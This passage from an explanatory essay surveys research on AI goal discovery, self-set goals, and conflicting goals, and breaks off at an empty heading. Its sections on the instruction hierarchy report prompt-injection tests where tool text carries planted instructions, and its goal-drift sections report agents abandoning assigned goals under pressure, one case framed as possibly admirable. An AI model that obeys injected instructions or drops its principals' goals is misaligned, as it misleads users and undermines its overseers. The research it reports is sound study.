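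Keeping a test's games secret prevents a model from memorising the solutions, but the model can still practise on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a company could generate millions of tasks resembling a test, have a model solve them and train it on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the two earlier tests, perhaps unintentionally. In one case, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours those tests use, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

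The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3 in the five months between its release and Astra's result. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can discover goals in new games of this type, but weaker evidence that it can do so in situations that look nothing like a grid puzzle.

### Finding a goal and having one

The designer of each ARC-AGI-3 game decides how to win it and writes that condition into the code. In a sample game in ARC Prize's instructions for developers, for example, the player wins by clicking on every object until none are left. The player has to discover the winning condition, so ARC-AGI-3 tests goal discovery. ARC Prize also supplies the aim of winning. The prompt it published in March begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

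ARC Prize's description of the test has changed over time. In August 2025, ARC Prize asked whether a player could set its own intermediate goals when the ultimate goal was unknown. The March paper went further and called goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy", in which the agent decides what to aim for "based on its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". By September, the definition required agents to "identify target future states with only sparse rewards", meaning feedback that comes rarely, such as when a level ends.

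The September wording fits the games better. Suppose a player of ls20 lost interest in the box and tried to visit every corner of the maze instead. The player would have chosen its own goal, but pursuing it would only lower the score, as it would under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

"Intrinsic drive" does describe one part of the task. The player receives no reward until the first level ends, so something else has to prompt it to touch the marked square. In a person, this might be curiosity, but a model that has been told to win and knows that games usually have a hidden rule has enough reason to investigate without being curious. The score does not show which of these prompted the player.

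Intermediate goals are harder to classify. Nobody tells the player to rotate the pattern before going to the box, but the player chooses that step only because it leads to a win, just as the agent looks for flights only because it has to book a holiday. Faisal reports from the December results that ARC Prize's team said recent AI work in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, among them "goal acquisition". Here too, the system had to choose only the steps of the proof, because the hypothesis had been stated in 1859.

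ARC Prize accepts that the games have closed-ended goals and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will address the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Scoring will be harder than in ARC-AGI-3, where a program can check whether the player has met the win condition. If the designers of ARC-AGI-4 decide in advance which inventions count, a system could again succeed by working out what they had in mind.

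## Can AI systems generate goals of their own?

A system could do well on ARC-AGI-3 without ever coming up with a goal itself, so the ability to generate goals needs separate evidence. What counts as evidence depends on what "a goal of its own" means, and researchers use the phrase in at least three senses.

One kind of goal an AI system can generate is a subgoal, a step towards a task that somebody else has set. An agent that has to book a holiday, for example, might search for flights. *The self-organization of goals*, part of an online book about the theory of intelligence, calls subgoals derivative and the goals they serve original. People spend much of their day on subgoals too. An employee whose manager wants a report by Friday might decide to interview three colleagues for it, which doesn't seem different in kind from the agent's search.

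A goal can also come from a built-in drive. An engineer can make a robot that earns reward by getting better at things, and the robot will then set itself exercises the engineer never thought of. People did not choose their innate drives, such as hunger and curiosity, which *The self-organization of goals* treats as people's original goals. Unlike evolution, the engineer had a purpose in mind, but both the robot and the person start with a drive and work out particular goals from it.

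In the most demanding sense, a self-generated goal is an end that no designer or user specified, like the retired teacher's map of birds' nests. Such ends can grow out of subgoals, as when a man takes up running to lose weight and still runs every morning years after reaching his target. *The self-organization of goals* calls this "goal alienation" and expects it in any system that lacks the resources to remember why it adopted each of its goals. The teacher's interest also has causes, perhaps a parent who knew the names of birds. If having causes disqualified a goal, people would have no goals of their own. The equivalent in an AI system would be an end that arose from its training without any developer intending it.

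In any of these senses, a system has to adopt a goal as well as propose it. The psychologists Andrew Elliot and James Fryer define a goal as a mental representation of something in the future that one is committed to approaching or avoiding.

### How an agent can set its own exercises

Most research on built-in drives concerns autotelic agents, which invent, select and practise their own goals. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "end". Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general procedure. For a robot in a playroom, it might go like this:

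1. The robot proposes a goal, such as having one block on top of another. It needs both a description of the goal and a way to measure whether it has succeeded.
2. It estimates how much it would gain from practising this goal now, compared with others.
3. It tries to stack the blocks.
4. It judges the result with its own measure of success, since nobody else is keeping score.
5. It updates its behaviour and its estimates. More advanced agents also revise how they describe goals and measure success.

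A robot can still learn from a failed attempt. If it tries to stack two blocks and the top one falls off and lands beside the other, the robot can treat the attempt as a successful example of putting two blocks side by side.

Step 2 is where the drive comes in. Some curious agents earn reward for surprise, but a robot like that might watch a flickering screen forever, because it could never predict the next picture. Many autotelic agents use learning progress instead, which is the change in their success rate on a goal:

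$$\text{LP}(g) = \left| \, p_{\text{now}}(g) - p_{\text{before}}(g) \, \right|$$

Here $p_{\text{now}}(g)$ is the agent's current chance of achieving goal g, and $p_{\text{before}}(g)$ is its chance some time ago. Future improvement would be the ideal measure, but it can't be observed in advance, so the agent uses recent improvement as a guide. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so the agent also practices skills that are getting worse.

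| Goal | Success rate before | Success rate now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a ball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Touch the ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Roll the ball to the wall | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A robot that practised in proportion to learning progress would spend two-thirds of its time on stacking and one-third on rolling. It would spend no time on picking up the ball, which it can already do, or on reaching the ceiling, which it cannot do. But a goal that is too hard for now also shows zero learning progress, so the robot has to try some goals at random or it will never detect when one becomes learnable.

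Colas and colleagues call any agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even from a fixed list. Whether the label applies therefore depends on what one counts as part of the agent. For example, Agent57, a program that plays video games, has a mechanism that sets the balance between curiosity and the game's score before each round. Its designers did not describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 is autotelic if one counts the mechanism as part of the agent.

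### Choosing among 25,000 goals

A robot with four goals can measure its progress by recording its attempts at each, but this stops working when there are thousands of goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 500,000 attempts to spread over 25,000 goals, an average of 20 per goal, which is too few to measure a change in success rate reliably.

The goals came from Little-Zoo, a text game in which the player picks up objects and uses them to grow plants and animals. A goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, and there are about 20 million combinations. Most are impossible for reasons that are not obvious. For instance, the player cannot grow a lion in a scene without water, because growing a lion requires plants, and plants require water. In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, so an agent that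 chose goals at random would rarely practise growing one.

Gaven and colleagues trained two versions of Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. One played the game, and the other, called MAGELLAN, read the description of a goal and predicted the player's chance of success. After each batch of attempts, training moved MAGELLAN's predictions closer to the actual results. The researchers kept older versions of the predictor and calculated learning progress by comparing the current prediction for a goal with an earlier one. Because a language model represents similar descriptions in similar ways, practice at growing one plant also changed the predictions for other plants. The agent chose goals at random at first. Later it did so only a fifth of the time and otherwise favoured goals with high learning progress.

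Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals: picking at random, keeping a separate record for each goal, and tracking progress on groups of goals that experts had defined, including one for all impossible goals. Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% on every type of possible goal. The agent with expert groups learned faster because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once.

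The researchers also checked how well each method predicted the agent's success on goals it had never practised. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates, where 0 is perfect.

| Type of goal | Number among 25,000 | MAGELLAN | Separate records | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 800 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
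| Grow a herbivore | 175 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 25 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The perfect score in the last row is misleading. With separate records, the agent has no information about a new goal and predicts failure by default. The agent never learned to grow carnivores, so that prediction happened to be right.

MAGELLAN is good evidence that a language model can learn to predict where practice will lead to improvement. But people wrote all the instructions and the program that checks for success, and they decided that the agent should seek learning progress, so it doesn't show that the agent can invent goals. People seem to use a similar signal. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who were free to choose between learning activities kept track of their own progress. But a person's curiosity competes with hunger, friendship and the need to earn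 a living, whereas this agent had no competing needs.

### A model that writes its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own training problems. Each problem is built around a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. For example, the program might double a number and add one, so an input of 3 gives 7. The model proposes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The computer rejects programs that crash, use risky functions or give a different output when run again. The same model then tries to work out a missing part: the output, an input that would produce the output, or the program, given example inputs and outputs.

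The model earns reward for solving problems and also for proposing good ones. If it solves a proposed problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for having proposed it is:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As with learning progress, a problem that the model always or never solves earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but their formula favours the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve. A problem solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, while one solved half the time earns 0.5. The reward also measures current difficulty rather than improvement. If the model's success rate on a type of problem stayed at one in eight, those problems would keep earning 0.875, although learning progress would be zero.

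The method still worked well. Training that started from a single program that returns its input unchanged raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths benchmarks. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people, although some of those models did better at maths. Larger models gained more. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

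This model has more freedom than the agent in Little-Zoo, because the problems it writes are not listed in advance. But its goals still come from a built-in drive, and people chose both that drive and the three types of problem.

### What agents do without a task

Neither system could show whether a model has goals that nobody specified, because both had a reward to pursue. Other researchers have removed the task and the reward and watched what language-model agents do.

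Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, tested whether Qwen3-4B, a small model that could read and write files, could set its own tasks. Its instructions were to be curious and, if the user had no request, to propose a task and carry it out. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for finding perfect numbers. These are common exercises in programming courses, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to the model's training data. It often repeated tasks because it had not recorded that they were done. When users asked for something more original, it complied on the next run but did not save the advice, so the change soon faded.

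Larger models are more inventive. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each. The prompt said that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run had ten cycles, with the final response from one cycle serving as a private note for the next. The models could save memories and send messages to a human operator, but could not do anything else. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

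| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Reflected on its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in its next cycle, got it wrong, and designed a revised experiment. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and differences in how the models were built, and does not claim that the models are self-aware.

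The consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Opus across three runs each is weak evidence of a lasting preference. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, between 0 and 0.2, and at such low settings a model given the same prompt tends to start in much the same way. The operator's answers may also have influenced some runs. For example, the operator told one Gemini agent that the point was to see what emerged when an agent could investigate whatever interested it.

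*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much longer study, which put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its memory of the session, except for the files it had saved.

The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew pictures with the cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They came to favor different activities even though they all started in the same situation. One drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time to find a shape it had not tried. It never climbed a hill, because it had recorded early on that jumping was useless.

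Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had never seen the island. One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The cubes provided were enough for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard produces more cubes. Eight of the experienced agents and two of the newcomers built more than two towers. In another task, the experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the tallest hill, and the newcomers put 3.5. In a third task, building the tallest possible tower, the two groups did about equally well.

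The improvement came from the agents' notes. When the researchers deleted everything that one agent had written about breaking the rock, its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent did better at building a tall tower after the researchers deleted its mistaken belief that it could not reliably place one block on another. These tests show that the agents learned something useful while pursuing goals of their own choosing. No group spent 30 hours practising tasks set by the researchers, so it is unclear whether the agents learned more than they would have from assigned exercises.

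### Is an invitation to choose a goal an assignment?

All three prompts invited the agents to find something to do. Szeider's included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". On the island, a file described each agent as curious and easily bored, and any agent that stopped received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." One could reasonably object that these agents were carrying out an assignment to pick a goal and appear busy.

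If a teacher tells a class to choose projects, the teacher is the reason each pupil has one, but a pupil who decides to measure how fast snails move has still chosen the topic herself. Similarly, the objection is strong as an explanation of why the agents had goals at all, but weaker as an explanation of which goals they had. Szeider's prompt does not mention ants, yet one o3 agent spent most of its run on an algorithm inspired by them, while Opus agents with the same prompt wrote about identity and paradox. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents with a much shorter prompt and without the file about curiosity, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. However, these agents still received the automatic messages, and being on an island full of blocks was itself a strong hint about what to do.

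The agents' behavior also depended on the model. With the full prompt, agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities than those based on Opus 4.7, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. If the agents were only following instructions, then similarly capable models understood the same instructions very differently, which would need explaining. Differences in training could account for this, much as upbringing helps explain why children develop different interests.

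The need for automatic messages supports the objection. Cloos and colleagues report that the model often declared itself finished and waited for a reply, and that without the hourly resets it became less active after a few hours and tended to fall into idle loops. People can be idle too, but they get bored or hungry and start doing something. A language model computes nothing until an input arrives, so something outside it has to start it. These agents could decide what to do and keep at it for a long time, but the harness had to prompt them to start.

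However, an agent can receive input that doesn't invite it to do anything. A harness could send it only the time every few minutes and let it switch itself off until the next day without penalty. If the agent still started projects and returned to them, the prompt would no longer be a good explanation for why it did so.

Commitment is easier to study with existing agents. One agent on the island claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, then checked the timing and found that it had been grabbing the cube before the cube left its hand. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody was scoring the attempts, so the goal seems to have guided its behaviour, although training models to check their work could produce the same behaviour. Researchers could learn more by interrupting an agent halfway through a project, offering it an equally easy alternative, and seeing which it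 chose.

### Assistants that act before anyone asks

Commercial agents now start work without a specific request. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, keep working in the background on a computer of their own and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive plans. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Plus subscribers got access on December 2.

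OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that a Dot will find ways to help "before you ask". In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks whether the shop matches lower prices and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

Seeking a refund is still a subgoal, even though the user never mentioned one. The Dot infers that the user, like nearly everyone, would like to save money, and looks for a way to do it. It is inferring intent without a request to interpret, so it can go wrong in the same ways as when it interprets a request. A Dot that rearranged a volunteer rota to fix a clash might not know that two of the volunteers had asked to be kept apart. Asking for approval limits the damage from wrong guesses.

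A Dot with a goal of its own might instead spend the night comparing the histories of television manufacturers because it found them interesting, and the user would probably want to cancel the subscription. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to train assistants to take initiative only in pursuit of the user's goals, so the behaviour of these products is poor evidence about whether AI systems could have goals of their own.

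### Choosing a research question

In mathematics, people have set the best-known goals for AI. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had been given about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt per problem. As with the Riemann hypothesis, the model did not have to decide which questions were worth asking.

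The o3 agent in Szeider's study chose a question. It began with how ants find short routes by following one another's scent trails, a behaviour that programmers imitate in route-planning algorithms. While looking at how these algorithms fail, it had what it called a new idea, a negative scent that warns others away from bad routes. It wrote out an algorithm, analysed a simple case mathematically, planned an experiment and wrote the code. It could not run the code, but it found four bugs by tracing through it step by step.

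This is how a researcher might develop a project, but the idea was not new. James Montgomery and Marcus Randall had proposed "anti-pheromone" for the same family of algorithms in 2002. The agent had no internet access to check this, and it may have been repeating something from its training data. The run shows that o3 could pick a sensible question and pursue it, but not that it could recognise one that was still unanswered.

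The island provides a better example, on a very small scale. Six of the agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. One of them reasoned that the block picks up the thrower's speed. It tested this by also throwing while falling, and the block went less high, as predicted. Cloos and colleagues had not known that their simulator allowed the higher throws. When they deleted the discovery from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the tallest hill without climbing. But the agents could also settle on bad explanations. One concluded that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulated world has no air.

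A question can be useful to the agent that asks it without being worthwhile to anyone else. Absolute Zero rewards problems that are hard for the model, and rewards based on learning progress favour skills that are changing, but neither would distinguish an important conjecture from an equally difficult crossword. Colas and colleagues accept that judging open-ended systems is partly subjective, because people want these systems to produce behaviour they find interesting.

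A fair test could still use human judgement. Mathematicians and a model could read the same papers and each write 50 questions about the same area. A strong AI system could then try to answer all 100, and experts who did not know where each question came from would rate how much the answers added to the field. Until recently, such a test might have taken decades, because people would have had to answer the questions themselves.

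## Can AI systems hold conflicting goals and choose between them?

Agents on a simulated island could switch from building towers to bowling without letting anyone down. A father who has promised to attend a school play and to send a client a report at the same hour has a harder decision, because either choice lets someone down.

Burnell and colleagues group together several kinds of conflict that make different demands. In the Stroop task, a habit interferes with a clear goal. When a company tells a chatbot to reply only in English and a customer asks for French, two instructions clash, and the chatbot has to determine which takes precedence. When a friend asks for an honest opinion of a bad poem, honesty and kindness both matter, and nobody has ranked them.

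### When a habit gets in the way

In 2001, Matthew Botvinick, who later co-wrote DeepMind's taxonomy, and four colleagues published an account of how people handle tasks like the Stroop task. The word "red" in blue ink prompts two responses, "red" and "blue". Reading is the more practised skill, so "red" starts with an advantage. Botvinick and colleagues proposed that a monitor in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, detects that both responses are active and signals a need for more control. Other regions then direct more attention to the ink colour, which strengthens "blue". For two competing responses, their measure of conflict amounts to:

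$$\text{conflict} \propto a_{\text{red}} \times a_{\text{blue}}$$

Each *a* stands for how active a response is. If one response is at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the product is 0.09. If both are at 0.5, the product is 0.25, so evenly matched responses produce more conflict.

The extra attention carries over to the next item, which would explain why people do better on a conflicting item when it follows another conflicting item. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this effect as a signature of human cognitive control. But the monitor only signals that something needs attention and does not choose the goal. In these tasks the experimenter has already chosen it, whereas the father would still have to decide between his promises after noticing that they clash.

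Hou and colleagues found a large Stroop effect in open-weight models, but it was much smaller in those with at least 27 billion parameters. Their models also did better on the flanker task, which requires reporting the middle symbol in a row and ignoring its neighbours. Conflicting neighbours raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), two models scored 100% on a Stroop task that stated the word and its ink colour in a sentence. However, text versions present both colours as words, so they lack the conflict between reading and colour naming that makes the task hard for people.

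Models that accept images can take a test closer to the original. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) showed several of them 100 colour words and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" Most did much worse when the ink colour didn't match the word. But the question was deliberately ambiguous, so a model that answered with the written colour may have interpreted the question differently rather than failed to override a habitual response. Rewording the question for one model changed the size of the effect but did not remove it.

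A model's habit of using words in their usual senses can also interfere with its goal. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), small models had to use familiar words in newly defined senses, and the usual meaning interfered in 92% of cases when the new one was arbitrary. These conflicts are between a habit and a goal, whereas choosing between two goals also requires a rule for making the choice.

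### Four ways to combine goals

Suppose an agent has three plans for preparing a report and scores each from 0 to 1 on speed and accuracy. Plan A scores (1, 0), plan B (0.45, 0.45) and plan C (0, 1). No plan beats B on both goals, but whether the agent chooses B depends on how it combines the scores.

| Rule | How it works | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by a weight and add the results | A or C, never B |
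| Strict priority | Compare plans on the more important goal, and use the other only to break ties | A if speed comes first, C if accuracy does |
| Hard constraint | Rule out plans that fall short on one goal, then maximise the other | B, if accuracy must be at least 0.4 and speed matters after that |
| Maximin | Choose the plan whose worst score is highest | B |

If speed has weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, plan A scores w, plan C scores 1 − w, and plan B scores 0.45 for every w. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so A or C always beats B. If B scored 0.55 on both speed and accuracy, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

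An agent that tossed a coin between A and C would average 0.5 on both goals, slightly better than B, so choosing B is not always wiser. Tossing a coin might suit a company that needs hundreds of rough reports, but not a lawyer who needs one report for a trial, because each report would fail completely on either speed or accuracy.

Each rule can also go wrong. Strict priority ranks a plan scoring (1, 0) above one scoring (0.99, 1), giving up all accuracy for a 0.01 gain in speed. Hard constraints may rule out every plan, as they would if the father treated both promises as unbreakable. Maximin ranks (0.45, 0.45) above (0.44, 1), and it treats 0.45 on speed as equal to 0.45 on accuracy.

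All four rules select from a fixed list of options, but people often resolve a conflict by coming up with a new option. A toddler who wants both to explore and to stay close to a parent can wander off and keep looking back. The father could ask the client for two more hours.

### Training on a single number

Reinforcement learning usually reduces a response's strengths and weaknesses to one number, the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of speed and accuracy, developers cannot get plan B by adjusting the weights. The best plan switches directly from C to A when the weight on speed passes 0.5.

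The difficulty comes from adding the two scores. The lower of the two scores and their product are also single numbers, and each is highest for B. The product, for example, is 0.2025 for B and zero for the others. But developers would have to calculate either reward separately for each report. If they averaged speed and accuracy over many reports first, an agent that alternated between A and C would score 0.5 on both and beat B.

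A single number also doesn't show which goal the agent failed to meet. With equal weights, A and C both earn 0.5, although one report is late and the other is wrong. The designer also has to decide how the goals combine before training starts, so the designer resolves the conflict rather than the agent, as in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

Another language model often supplies the reward by judging responses, and it may rank the goals wrongly. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's, judge models tended to rate responses that obeyed the user higher. On one set of simple conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A model trained on these judgments would learn to follow the user over the developer, even if the developer intended the opposite.

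### Whose instruction comes first?

Developers of AI products give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. The model may also read text from tools, such as web pages or emails, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared existing models to an operating system that lets any program do anything. They proposed training models to resolve conflicts between instructions by a strict order of priority, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text from tools.

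*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, a user asked for something the system prompt prohibited, such as saying a forbidden word. In others, text from a tool contained instructions meant to redirect the user's task. The table shows how often models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool |
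|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Some of the failures came from weakly worded rules. When the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance in a comparable set of direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Models also obeyed a ban on one particular tool more often (89.5%) than a ban on all tools (53.2%).

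A model can score high without recognising authority, since it may prefer whatever the system prompt asks for. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for this with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. They swapped which instruction came from the system, and also put both in the user's message. Eight models followed either instruction at least 94% of the time when it appeared alone. When the instructions conflicted, they followed the system's instruction between 10% and 96% of the time.

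Moving an instruction into the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, but made Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less likely to do so. Llama's behaviour therefore depended on where the instruction came from, but it reversed the intended order of priority.

Agents may have to rank many more sources of instructions than these, including other agents, members of a group chat and several files of guidelines. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, labelled instructions with up to 12 levels of privilege and told models which levels take priority. GPT-5.4 passed about 40% of the 853 tasks, and no model reached 50%.

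A single broken instruction failed the whole task. The coding tasks had an average of six winning style instructions, so a model with an 86% chance of following each one would follow all six only about 40% of the time. Accuracy also fell as the number of levels rose, even though the benchmark can vary this number without changing how many instructions the model has to follow. Only the order of the levels should matter, but models' results also changed with the exact numbers used as labels. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, changing only the format of the labels lowered accuracy by more than 8%.

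### When both values are legitimate

A ranking of sources does not help when a single request brings two good principles into conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a user has to present to the board in half an hour. The user wants a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Complying could mislead the board, but adding caveats would disregard a clear instruction.

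The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They had language models write requests that set two of these values against each other, kept more than 300,000 varied ones, and collected answers from twelve models. A language model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The twelve models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Answers from Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, those from Gemini favoured emotional depth, and those from OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

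Part of the disagreement between models seems to come from their specifications, the documents in which companies set out how models should behave. OpenAI's specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also restricts dangerous information. If a user asks for information that could help either a researcher or a criminal, a model may break one of these principles whether it answers or refuses. The share of requests on which all five OpenAI models broke the specification was 0.7% where they disagreed little and 9.7% where they disagreed most.

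Three other language models decided by majority vote whether an answer complied, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Some apparent violations may therefore be differences of interpretation. Disagreement between models is also weak evidence of conflict within one, because Claude and Grok could each resolve every trade-off consistently and still disagree with each other.

### One scale for every outcome?

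Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claimed that large models do have consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices were transitive, meaning that a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Larger models broke this rule less often. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² to allow for wavering:

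$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left( \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}} \right)$$

Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

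Critics reply that the answers depend too much on how researchers ask. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that leading models' cultural preferences were highly unstable across presentation formats. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues summarize several other studies as showing that models share some core values but follow them inconsistently across contexts.

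Both findings can be true. A model might answer thousands of questions consistently in one format and give different but equally consistent answers in another. A stronger test would fit the utilities to choices between pairs and then use them to predict ratings, or what the model does as an agent. If the predictions failed, the utilities would describe how the model answers a questionnaire rather than what it values.

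Coherent preferences also don't show how a model combines its goals, or whether it weighs all of them or ignores all but one. An agent that always chose plan B by the maximin rule would have transitive preferences, and so would one that cared only about speed.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

An agent may start with a clear goal and lose it over a long run, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt gave an agent a goal, such as maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then came under pressure from news stories and emails to pursue the opposite goal, but was never ordered to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal. If an agent invests 80% in them without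 pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, scores for the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A prompt telling them to completely ignore emissions greatly reduced drift. In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds.

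Length alone did not seem to cause the drift. When the researchers filled the first phase with a single repeated token, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' earlier actions with random sentences, drift grew as these examples accumulated. This suggests that agents drift partly by copying what they have already done, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

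*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Apart from GPT-4o mini, the models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued to drift in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 kept to its goal consistently in every version of the trading test.

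How closely a model followed the instruction hierarchy did not predict whether it would drift from its goal. When a user directly contradicted the goal in the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it readily inherited GPT-4o mini's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user in these conflicts, but it reliably switched goals when the system prompt changed.

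Drift can also depend on which value an agent has to give up. Saebo and colleagues gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, with a rule that favoured one value over another and comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule put security first, GPT-5 mini kept following it. However, comments about usefulness led Grok Code Fast 1 to break a rule protecting privacy.

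These scores count every departure from the first instruction as a failure, which is not always fair. In one of Menon and colleagues' simulations, a hospital agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and was pressured to deviate by critically ill patients dying in the queue. An agent that began treating the sickest first would score badly, although many people would admire its choice. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed criterion for goal drift. A useful criterion would have to distinguish an agent that forgets its goal from one that has reasons to abandon it, and ideally credit an agent that reports the problem.

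### Compromising or dropping a goal

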